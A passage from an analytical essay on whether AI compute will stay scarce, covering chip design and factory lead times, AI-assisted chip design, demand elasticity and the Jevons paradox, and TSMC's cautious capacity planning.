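| Chip design | 28–34 months | May to November 2029 |
| Chip factory | 3½–6 years | Autumn 2030 to autumn 2032 |

These projects can run at the same time, so a company that needs all of them waits only as long as the slowest one takes. The design would be ready for the factory between mid-2028 and early 2029, around the time the data centre was finished. Both would then have to wait for the new chip factory, and the first servers would run in autumn 2030 at the earliest. A six-month respin would probably make no difference to that date, but if TSMC already had capacity for the chip, it would delay the first servers by six months.

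### A new generation every year

Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators, or a major revision of the last one, about once a year. Each takes two to three years to develop, so the company has two or three designs in progress at any time. OpenAI also overlaps its chip projects. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the second generation as deep in development and a third as taking shape, months before the first was due to go into use.

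A yearly release schedule is therefore little evidence that the ideas in a chip are recent. A company could hire enough teams to release a chip every six months, and each chip would still reflect decisions made two or three years earlier.

Problems outside the chip itself can also delay the release schedule. Nvidia planned a new rack called Kyber for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems with a circuit board in the rack had delayed it to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the following week that the company's roadmap was intact, but he did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

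### Chips designed for older workloads

Design time also supports a different version of the shortage argument, in which there may be enough chips, but they suit the software of a few years ago. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of AI in chip design, says chip companies have to predict their customers' work years ahead while AI keeps changing. Even Nvidia called it "absurd" to assume that it had predicted the rise of AI agents while developing its Vera processor, and credited general principles and "product intuition" instead (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment*).

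Reasoning models are an example of such a shift. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, six months after Nvidia unveiled its Blackwell chips. These models generate long intermediate steps before they answer, so they spend much more of their time generating text than earlier models did. Generating text places different demands on a chip than processing a prompt does.

When a model writes, the chip must fetch the parameters from memory for every token, as in the Kimi K2.6 example. When the model reads a prompt, the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for all the tokens. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits reading, and memory speed usually limits writing. Even when one fetch of the parameters serves many users, the chip must still fetch each user's stored context separately. The shift to reasoning thus favoured chips with faster memory relative to their arithmetic.

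Jalapeño gives a rough idea of how much a better fit is worth. OpenAI designed it around this kind of work, and measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per watt as on Blackwell systems at full load. It also returned complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests, consider the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair. Jalapeño uses a newer generation of memory, and its real competitor is Rubin, which produces almost the same number of tokens per dollar. (Rubin used a technique for speeding up writing that Jalapeño did not yet have.)

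So fit probably accounts for less than a twofold difference in output at full load. Even if it explained all of the 1.9-fold difference, its effect would equal about eight or nine months of growth in the computing power of new AI chips sold. A poor fit can make a shortage worse, but its effect seems too small to cause a severe one by itself.

Programmable chips reduce the problem further. Engineers can rewrite the software that divides a model's work across a GPU without changing the chip, and GPUs designed before reasoning models existed can still run them. Rents for Nvidia's older Hopper chips even rose in early 2026. Adapting the software has also become quicker. OpenAI's engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to get three outside models that were not in the original plan running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at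 some settings in under two weeks.

Software can't make memory faster, so some of the mismatch remains. The mismatch is likely to be worse for specialised chips. A company could buy some chips for reading and others for writing, each better at its job, but if the balance of work then changed, one group would sit idle while the other ran short. According to Shan and colleagues, the balance has already changed significantly as AI moved from simple answers to reasoning and then to agents. OpenAI chose one kind of chip for both jobs for this reason.

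### What AI has done to chip design

AI could weaken premise 2 by making design much faster. Huxiu's analysis claims that AI is already cutting the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Companies that sell design tools report larger gains on particular tasks. Wang lists up to tenfold productivity from Cadence, up to 50-fold faster production of validated RTL from Synopsys, and one check cut from five weeks to under a day. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports a start-up's claim that it can cut design times from months to days. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reports that Synopsys has announced seven AI agents for chip design, due for general release by the end of 2026.

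Some of these gains are probably real, since chip companies use such tools themselves, including Nvidia (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*). But Wang points out that the vendors chose their own tasks and baselines, and that none of the figures measures the schedule of a whole chip.

Jalapeño is the best evidence that AI can speed up the design of a whole chip, and OpenAI says that AI enabled its nine-month schedule. Broadcom's reuse of much of its logic from one custom chip to the next, which Tom's Hardware notes, may also have helped. Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. The specific savings OpenAI attributes to AI are modest, with 10% less area for the circuits that multiply matrices and 8% less for those that process lists of numbers.

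Evidence from the wider industry is less impressive. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. The survey counts older machine-learning methods as AI. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging, but their work was not timed. Over the two years to 2026, first-silicon success fell from 14.4% to 5%. Respins are still common despite the use of AI, though the fall doesn't show that AI made chips worse, because the chips were also getting more complex.

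Wang uses some simple arithmetic to explain why a large gain on one task can have little effect on the whole project. If a task takes a fraction *f* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing the design takes 20% of a project's time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.23 times faster.

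Wang applies the same idea to a whole chip project, using invented figures. Specification and logic take 15% of the time, verification 35%, layout 20%, manufacturing 20% and testing the finished chip 10%. In the middle scenario, specification and logic become four times faster, verification twice as fast and layout 1.25 times as fast. Manufacturing barely changes, and testing gets slightly faster. After a small allowance for extra checking, the project takes 32% less time.

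That would shorten the 28 to 34 months in the table to 19 to 23 months. Tools are improving so fast that this estimate may prove too cautious. But by Wang's proportions, manufacturing and testing would still take 30% of the original time even if design took no time.

### Why factories don't speed up with design

AI can explore many designs at once, but a factory has to build a chip's layers in order, and each layer takes time to deposit and etch. AI and faster computers help in limited ways. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported a 40- to 60-fold speed-up in calculating the patterns for masks, the templates that factories use to print circuits, but that calculation happens before a wafer enters the factory. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that links AI to 3–5% more output from equipment in selected uses. That increase may not get any particular chip out sooner, because the wafers may be waiting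 for a different machine.

Construction depends even less on chip design. Builders have to put up the factory and its clean rooms, then install machines that other companies make to order, and finishing a design a year early doesn't speed up any of this.

Better design tools could still save factory time by preventing respins. Wang expresses the expected delivery time as the time for a first pass plus, for each possible respin, its probability times the delay it causes. If each respin adds six months and better verification cuts the average number from two to one, the chip arrives six months earlier on average, the same saving as cutting an 18-month design phase by a third. More careful verification could therefore deliver a chip sooner even if the verification itself takes longer.

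A better design can also get more compute out of each wafer, which has been a major source of growth in supply, but it can't increase the number of wafers. Jalapeño's main computing die uses the same generation of TSMC's process as Rubin's, so both chips need capacity at the same factories. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to build one. If AI makes chip design cheap and quick, more companies will have finished designs and need somewhere to make them.

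## Whether more efficient software needs fewer chips or more

Premise 3 of the shortage argument, that advances in software raise the demand for chips, is true of some advances and doubtful for others. New capabilities add to demand because they let people run tasks that nobody ran before, such as having a coding agent work for hours without supervision. Efficiency gains let a model do the same task with less computation, so at first they reduce the need for chips. They add to demand only if customers respond to lower prices by buying much more. The few measurements so far suggest that, over a few months, customers buy roughly enough to offset the saved computation.

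### The rebound condition

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, describe two opposing effects. A more efficient engine burned less coal for each unit of output, but it also made the output cheaper, so people bought more of it. Economists call the resulting extra fuel use the rebound effect. When it exceeds the original saving, they call it backfire or the Jevons paradox.

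The same reasoning applies to chips. Suppose an AI task takes *c* units of compute and each unit has a fixed price, so the price of the task is proportional to *c*. Suppose also that demand has a constant price elasticity *e*, which means that a 1% lower price leads customers to buy about *e*% more tasks. (This *e* has nothing to do with the one in Arrow's model.) The number of tasks is then proportional to c^(−e), and the compute they need is proportional to

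c × c^(−e) = c^(1 − e)

If software becomes *a* times as efficient, *c* falls to c/a, and the demand for compute changes by a factor of

a^(e − 1)

If efficiency triples, each task needs a third of the compute. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 5.2 times as many tasks and need about 73% more chips. With an elasticity of 0.8, they buy only 2.4 times as many tasks and need about 20% fewer chips.

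When the price elasticity of demand is 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price. When it is above 1, total spending rises as the price falls, a standard result that *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) sets out. Higher spending after a price cut is therefore a sign of elastic demand only if nothing else has changed.

The formula assumes that sellers pass the whole saving on to customers. If they pass on only part of it, so that the price falls by a factor of a^s with *s* between 0 and 1, chip demand changes by a factor of a^(se − 1) instead. If *s* is one half, chip demand in the example with an elasticity of 1.5 falls to 0.76 times its original level instead of rising to 1.73 times.

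Sellers pass some of the savings from efficiency on to customers. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT‑5.6 family, and 20% for the mid-range Terra, and attributed both to efficiency gains. The price of Sol, the most capable model, stayed the same. Across the market, effective token prices fell only 6% from January to the end of May 2026, according to YipitData's *AI & Software*, which tracks companies' cloud spending.

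An average price can hide large savings. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold over two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token barely changed, because they kept moving to more capable models.

The formula also holds the price of compute fixed. In a real shortage that price would rise and prevent some of the extra use. But a shortage is measured at the going price, so the formula correctly gives the number of chips customers would want at that price.

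### How much more customers buy

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model there at different prices, so the researchers could see how a seller's volume changed with its price while the model stayed the same.

A simple comparison that controlled for the date and for features such as speed gave an elasticity of 0.55. That figure is too low, because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing sellers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The researchers' preferred estimate, which also removed lasting differences between sellers, was 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so it isn't statistically distinguishable from 1.

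The true short-run figure for the whole market is probably lower, because a developer who switches to a cheaper seller adds to that seller's volume but not to the total. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap sellers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against a Jevons paradox in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic. It bases this partly on the heavy use of expensive models, but comparing models this way mixes the effect of price with that of quality.

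A sale in the summer of 2026 seemed to show much stronger responses. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts &amp; Jevons Paradox* reports that Luna cost 90% less for most of a 19-day period and that its daily tokens rose 13.8-fold. Terra cost 60% less and its tokens rose 5.6-fold. If price explained everything, the elasticities would be

ln 13.8 / ln 10 = 1.14 for Luna, and ln 5.6 / ln 2.5 = 1.88 for Terra

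But about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies' models. Both models were less than three weeks old when the sale began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. When the sale ended, their prices doubled, yet their combined daily use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the sale, so something other than price was clearly increasing it.

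Studies of ordinary cloud computing offer a rough comparison. Hull and Sattath cite an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013 and newer estimates of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. The table applies the formula to each figure.

| What customers bought | Elasticity | Chips needed if efficiency triples |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.25× |
| Cloud computing, newer estimates | 0.5 to 0.94 | 0.58× to 0.94× |
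| Open-weight models on OpenRouter, 2025 | 1.11 | 1.13× |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna on sale, 2026 | 1.14 | 1.17× |
| GPT‑5.6 Terra on sale, 2026 | 1.88 | 2.6× |

The long-run response could be much larger. A company that sees prices fall by 80% may need a year to redesign its customer service around AI, and estimates based on daily price changes can't capture that delayed response. Demirer and colleagues make this point and say a larger long-run response fits the huge growth in token use.

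*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) goes further and argues that demand has no natural limit. The supply of human writing once limited how much computation a developer could usefully use on a model, but a reasoning model can always think for longer. On this view, even software 1,000 times as efficient would lead to deeper reasoning and wider use. That may be right, but it assumes that the extra reasoning is worth its price, which is what an elasticity measures.

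### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 investors had to guess the elasticity. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had released its V3 model the month before. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the final training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the coverage treated it as the cost of the whole project. On January 20 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding, at a small fraction of the price.

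V3 was efficient to train, even if $5.6 million was not the full cost. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that training costs differed 63-fold between American and Chinese models, and attributes the gap to design, since the two countries paid about the same for each unit of computation. The design, called mixture of experts, passes each token through only part of the model, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

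On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Anyone who sold because cheaper AI would need fewer chips was in effect betting on an elasticity below 1. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, disagreed. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, and predicted that use of AI would soar as it became cheaper. Microsoft sells AI computing, so he had a financial interest in being right. Pat Gelsinger, who had recently left as head of Intel, made a similar argument.

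Chip demand did not fall. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world added 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and GPU rents rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which DeepSeek seemed to threaten most, went from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025.

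The investors who expected a slump were wrong, but this doesn't show that Nadella's explanation was right. An accelerator takes about six months to make, so most chips delivered in the first half of 2025 came from orders and plans made before R1. R1 also combined both kinds of progress. It was cheap per token, but as a reasoning model it wrote far more tokens per answer. Coding agents also improved greatly that year, which would have raised demand even without DeepSeek. The episode is good evidence that a large gain in efficiency needn't cause a slump in chip sales, but it is little help in judging whether sales would have been higher or lower without that gain.

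### Software also adds to supply

The strongest evidence against premise 3 is that better software immediately lets existing chips do more work. In its own data centres, OpenAI had GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. OpenAI reports that this helped cut the full cost of serving the model by 20%, and that separate experiments by Sol made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

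If compute accounts for most of the cost of serving a model, a 20% saving lets the same machines serve 1.25 times as many requests. Adding that much capacity with new chips takes almost three months at the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for the world's compute. Those chips also come from factories planned years earlier, whereas new kernels don't require a factory. OpenAI published its figures to advertise a price cut, but the size of the gain is believable because Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks of software work.

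A sudden gain in efficiency should ease a shortage before it makes one worse, even if the long-run elasticity is well above 1. The provider has the extra capacity on the first day, while customers may take months to find new uses for it. If the provider also keeps its token prices unchanged, as OpenAI did with Sol, customers have no price cut to respond to, and the spare capacity can go straight to people who were waiting.

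Laboratories can use some of that capacity themselves. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a research team can always run another experiment on an idle machine. That keeps the machines busy, but it doesn't mean the laboratory would rent more of them at the going price.

Epoch AI found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, which seems to show software adding to supply on a much larger scale. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures raw compute as arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and estimates capacity for agents by combining chip sales data with an index of how well each kind of hardware runs finished models. The index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), accounts for memory and the links between chips as well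 as arithmetic speed.

The index compares hardware, so the gap between 4.6 and 2.6 is poor evidence about software. Much of it probably comes from newer chips having faster memory and better connections, which matter more for running agents than arithmetic speed does. The gap still matters a good deal for the shortage argument, because comparing the demand for agents with the growth of raw compute understates the growth in supply by a factor of almost 1.8 in a single year.

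### New uses and heavier tasks

The best evidence for premise 3 is the growth in what people ask AI to do. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. That is a 330-fold increase, or about 18-fold a year. Chip demand can't have grown nearly as fast. The world's compute grew roughly tenfold in those two years, so if Google's share stayed about the same, each unit of its compute handled some 30 times as many tokens. Greater efficiency, smaller models and a shift of chips from other work could each explain part of this increase.

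Agents increase the computation in each task as well as the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a test of AI hardware, replays real coding sessions in which the text the model has to take into account grows past 100,000 tokens. If a session had 100 steps and each added 1,000 tokens, a model that reread everything at every step would process about 5 million tokens, compared with perhaps 1,000 for a simple question. Providers avoid this by storing the results of earlier steps, so the model processes only the 100,000 new tokens, which is 50 times fewer but still 100 times as many as for the simple question.

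The stored results take up memory. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the high-bandwidth memory beside the chip, so providers have to move some of this data to slower memory. When a customer switches from a chatbot to an agent, their memory use can therefore grow even faster than the amount of computation they need.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long, but even a few more months of it would add a lot to demand.

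In AI video, the number of chips needed depends heavily on how much use grows. Coignion and colleagues model specialised video services, which they estimate need about 73,000 GPUs in 2026. If people keep making the same number of videos at the same length and quality, better software and newer chips roughly halve the fleet by 2030. In their main scenario, with the same improvements, people make 12.8 times as many videos, which are also longer and sharper, and the fleet grows 44-fold. The increases in number, length and quality are assumptions, as is the software's improvement of only about 10% a year. To keep emissions flat in the main scenario, video software would have to become about four times as efficient each year. Coignion and colleagues consider that out of reach, though it is not far above the threefold yearly gain that *The Price of Progress* estimates for language models.

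New uses can also disappear, as when OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in 2026. A more capable model sometimes needs less computation because it makes fewer mistakes and reaches the answer in fewer steps, as OpenAI says of GPT‑5.6.

New models don't usually bring a visible jump in demand either. Demirer and colleagues marked the major releases of 2025 on a chart of OpenRouter's total tokens and saw an unusual rise with only one, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet got most of their customers from older versions. Demand on OpenRouter grew quickly but fairly smoothly that year, which is easier for chipmakers to plan for than sudden jumps.

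### Spending on compute

AI laboratories' budgets show that their demand for compute is growing faster than the world's supply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

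Events in early 2026 suggest that AI spending rose because customers could buy something they couldn't before, mainly better coding agents, rather than because costs fell. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the combination of falling costs and rising total spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox", but that term fits only if the lower costs caused the extra spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, while YipitData's effective token price fell by 6% over the first five months. For a price cut of that size to more than triple sales, the elasticity would have to be about 19, far above any estimate. YipitData's customers are not exactly Anthropic's, but the gap between the price cut and the sales growth is too large for that to matter much.

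The growth in Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending also overstates the growth in total demand. The two companies used only 15–20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow for some time by taking over chips others had been using. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another. Part of the increase in spending is due to higher rents.

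### Which kind of progress tightens the market

Combining the two kinds of progress takes one more factor. If new capabilities and new customers multiply the number of tasks people want at a given price by *g*, the demand for compute changes by

g × a^(e − 1)

The market tightens if demand for compute grows faster than supply, which grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If software for running models became 3 times as efficient in that year, then at the elasticity of 1.11 from OpenRouter, efficiency raised demand for compute by only 13%. For demand to keep up with supply, *g* would have had to be at least 2.3. Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, so for them *g* would have had to be about 4. Rents rose in the first half of 2026, so *g* was probably above the required level for part of the year.

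Without new capabilities and new customers, demand would have grown by 13% while supply grew by 160%, leaving a large surplus. Efficiency alone would have absorbed that supply only if the elasticity were almost 1.9. If customers also benefited from the yearly 1.5-fold improvement in chip price-performance, an elasticity of about 1.4 would be enough. The long-run elasticity might conceivably be that high, but no measurement of the whole market shows it.

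On this evidence, new capabilities make compute scarcer, while efficiency gains make it less scarce, especially in the first few months. Premise 3 therefore holds only as long as people keep finding new and more compute-intensive uses for AI. If models became much cheaper for a year or two without becoming much more useful, many of the chips already on order would be underused when they arrived.

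## Why delays in supply can produce both shortages and surpluses

Premise 4 of the shortage argument is that suppliers cannot foresee rises in demand well enough to build ahead of them. This is probably true, but on its own it gives as much reason to expect surpluses as shortages. Suppliers can forecast too little demand or too much, and the longer capacity takes to build, the larger either error grows. Caution leads suppliers to build too little, while high prices and inflated orders encourage them to build too much.

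### How a delay magnifies a forecasting error

Suppose suppliers need *L* years to add capacity and build for the demand they expect when it opens. They expect demand to grow by a factor of *f* a year, but it actually grows by a factor of *g*. If demand starts at *D*, capacity reaches D × f^L and demand reaches D × g^L, so

demand / capacity = (g/f)^L

A result above 1 means a shortage at the going price, and a result below 1 means a surplus. If suppliers plan two years ahead for demand that doubles every year, and it grows 2.5-fold a year instead, demand exceeds capacity by 56%. If it grows only 1.6-fold a year, 36% of the capacity is idle. The table gives the ratio for other lead times, assuming suppliers still plan for demand to double every year.

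| Lead time | Demand grows 1.6× a year | Demand grows 2× a year | Demand grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.89 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 1 year | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 4 years | 0.41 | 1 | 2.44 |

When suppliers forecast demand correctly, capacity matches it regardless of lead time. The formula includes neither the speed of software progress nor the gap between software and hardware. Rapid software progress therefore matters to the argument only if it makes demand harder to predict. It may well do so, since a new kind of model can change what customers want within months. But suppliers could plan more easily for ten years of rapid, steady progress than for ten years of slow progress with two surprises.

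TSMC's own forecasts suggest how large the errors can be. In October 2025 the company expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow slightly faster than the mid-40s percent a year, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. By January 2026 it had raised this to the mid to high 50s, over a five-year period. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to give a new figure because it kept rising, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If TSMC had built for growth of 45% and got 57%, demand would exceed capacity by 17% after two years and 49% after five. (These forecasts are for revenue, so they also reflect TSMC's prices.)

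### What happens to rents

Higher rents can close the gap by discouraging some customers. If demand has a constant price elasticity *e*, rents must change by a factor of

(demand / capacity)^(1/e)

With an elasticity of 1, rents must rise by 56% to clear a 56% excess of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers respond less to price, so rents must rise by 144%. When demand is only 64% of supply, rents must fall by 36% with an elasticity of 1, or by 59% with an elasticity of 0.5, before customers want all the machines.

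The formula can also be used to estimate excess demand from a price increase. GPU rents rose about 30% in early 2026, which would clear excess demand of 30% if the elasticity were 1, but only 14% if it were 0.5. The actual excess was probably larger, because providers were also limiting usage.

If suppliers make the same mistake every year, the ratio stays at 1.56. Rents rise once, by enough to clear the market, and then stay there. Compute is then expensive but no longer in shortage. A constant gap between expected and actual growth therefore doesn't produce repeated shortages, which require growth to keep changing.

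Even a single change can cause both a shortage and a surplus. Suppose demand has been doubling every year, then grows 2.5-fold a year for two years, then goes back to doubling. Suppliers still need two years to build, and they assume last year's growth rate will continue.

| Year | Growth in demand | Demand | Capacity | Demand / capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.5× | 250 | 200 | 1.25 |
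| 3 | 2.5× | 625 | 400 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2× | 1,250 | 1,563 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2× | 2,500 | 3,906 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 2× | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |

Suppliers plan year 4's new capacity in year 2, when demand has just jumped and they expect it to keep growing at the new pace. Two years of shortage lead to two years of surplus, although demand never falls. Another shortage occurs only if demand growth speeds up again.

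Growth in AI computing has changed pace at least once. Sales of new computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. These figures measure what suppliers managed to deliver, so demand may have moved differently.

### Why a supplier might choose to build too little

A supplier that knows the odds perfectly may still prefer to run short. Operations researchers explain this with the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Each paper too few costs the vendor the profit on a sale, Cu, and each paper too many costs what the vendor paid for it, Co. Buying one more paper makes sense as long as

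P(it sells) × Cu > P(it doesn't sell) × Co

The vendor should therefore stop at the quantity that is enough to meet demand with probability

Cu / (Cu + Co)

The retailer in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) follows the same rule of weighing the cost of an idle unit against the cost of a missing one, with a correction for interest. If the two costs are equal, the best capacity is the median of likely demand. If an idle unit costs twice as much as a missing one, the best capacity is the 33rd percentile of likely demand, and demand exceeds capacity two times in three.

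Suppose demand is equally likely to grow at a steady rate of 1.6, 2 or 2.5 times a year. After two years, it will be 2.56, 4 or 6.25 times today's level. A supplier that loses slightly more than twice as much on each idle unit as on each unit it is short should build only enough to meet the lowest of these. It will then never have a surplus, but demand will exceed its supply by 56% if growth is 2 times a year and by 144% if growth is 2.5 times.

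Suppliers' caution makes shortages more common but not necessarily more likely to recur, because supply has to ease in between. In a simple model, a decade consists of five two-year planning rounds, each with an independent surprise. If suppliers fall short half the time, the chance of a shortage, then relief, then another shortage is 50%. If they fall short two-thirds of the time, it rises only to 53%. If idle capacity costs nine times as much as missing capacity, they fall short 90% of the time and the chance drops to 25%, because the most common outcome is a single shortage that lasts the whole decade. Real rounds aren't independent, since unmet demand and spare machines carry over. Still, strong caution among suppliers is better evidence for one long shortage than for repeated ones.

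### TSMC's caution

Wei seems to fear idle factories more than missed sales. In January 2026 he said careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, considers this fear rational. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other firms design, and nearly all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines. These costs don't fall when orders do, and spare capacity can lower the foundry's prices for years.

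TSMC's accounts seem to imply the opposite. Its gross margin was 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. At the newer margin, a $100 wafer order costs $32.30 to fill and earns $67.70 in gross profit. Turning the order away therefore loses $67.70, while leaving the machines idle costs at most $32.30. Under the newsvendor rule, TSMC should build enough capacity to meet the 68th percentile of demand, which would leave it short only about one time in three.

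One explanation is that TSMC doesn't permanently lose most of the sales it can't make right away. A customer who can't get enough wafers from TSMC has few alternatives, so the order may arrive a year or two later. If TSMC permanently loses only a quarter of such sales, the cost of a missing unit falls to about $17 and the best target drops to the 34th percentile. The average margin also overstates the margin on new factories. TSMC expected the start of 2-nanometre production alone to reduce its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. And if a surplus lowered the price of every wafer, an idle unit would cost much more than $32.

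By the same reasoning, Thompson argues that only competition would make TSMC build more. He says TSMC has passed its risk to the big cloud companies, which lose revenue when they can't get chips. If TSMC had a strong rival, it would lose sales that it now only delays, which would raise Cu. That threat is still fairly distant, since Wei says changing chipmakers takes about five years.

Other companies in the chip supply chain may be just as cautious. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (2003), Cohen, Ho and colleagues studied a supplier of chip-making machines and one of its main customers. The customer shared forecasts of the machines it planned to buy, and the supplier had to decide when to start work. Of 143 forecast orders, the customer cancelled 43 and changed the delivery date of another 76. The researchers inferred from the supplier's starting times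 that it treated cancellation as about twice as costly as delay, and holding a finished machine as about three times as costly as delay.

This estimate is close to the 2-to-1 ratio in the newsvendor example, but the supplier was choosing when to start, not how much capacity to build. The estimate also assumes the supplier chose rationally, so a supplier that was merely slow would look cautious. It covers only one pair of companies around 2000.

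TSMC has become bolder about expanding since Thompson wrote. In July 2026 it raised its investment budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). TSMC also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, without a firm schedule. By October it had nearly 20 factories under construction, and Wei said it did not want to leave business to others, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

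But TSMC's investment is growing only slightly faster than its sales. Techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that the company kept investment at around 30% of revenue for three years. TSMC's quarterly results and its forecast for the fourth quarter imply revenue of about $176 billion in 2026, so investment of $62 billion would be about 35% of revenue. A company that invests a fairly steady share of its sales won't add capacity far ahead of them, even if its budget sets a record every year.

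Wei still doesn't claim to know whether TSMC is building enough. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure "whether in between there's a dip or not". In October he said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). This is good evidence for premise 4, since few people see more of the industry's orders than Wei does.

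### Customers who share the risk

A customer can get a supplier to build more by paying in advance or promising to buy a fixed amount, which lowers Co, the supplier's cost of an idle unit in the newsvendor rule. If an idle unit costs the supplier twice as much as a missing one, the supplier builds to the 33rd percentile of demand and falls short two times in three. If customers agree to cover half the cost of idle units, it builds to the 50th percentile. If they cover three quarters, it builds to the 67th and falls short one time in three.

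Some customers appear to be making such promises on a large scale. *Compute Shortage, Overbooked Components* (kakashiii111, 2026), by a pseudonymous investor, reports that Nvidia's annual filing listed more than $100 billion in commitments to buy from suppliers. In Terafab, the chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, the customer would go further and pay for the factory itself. TSMC was discussing the project in October, on the condition that TSMC would run any factory involved.

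These arrangements reduce the bias towards shortage but don't make forecasts more accurate. Nvidia has to pay for the parts even if its own customers change their minds, so an overestimate of demand still produces a surplus, though Nvidia bears more of the loss. An AI laboratory's promise to rent a data centre also protects nobody if the laboratory goes bankrupt. Capacity that one company has reserved isn't available to others, so smaller buyers may face a shortage even when total capacity is adequate.

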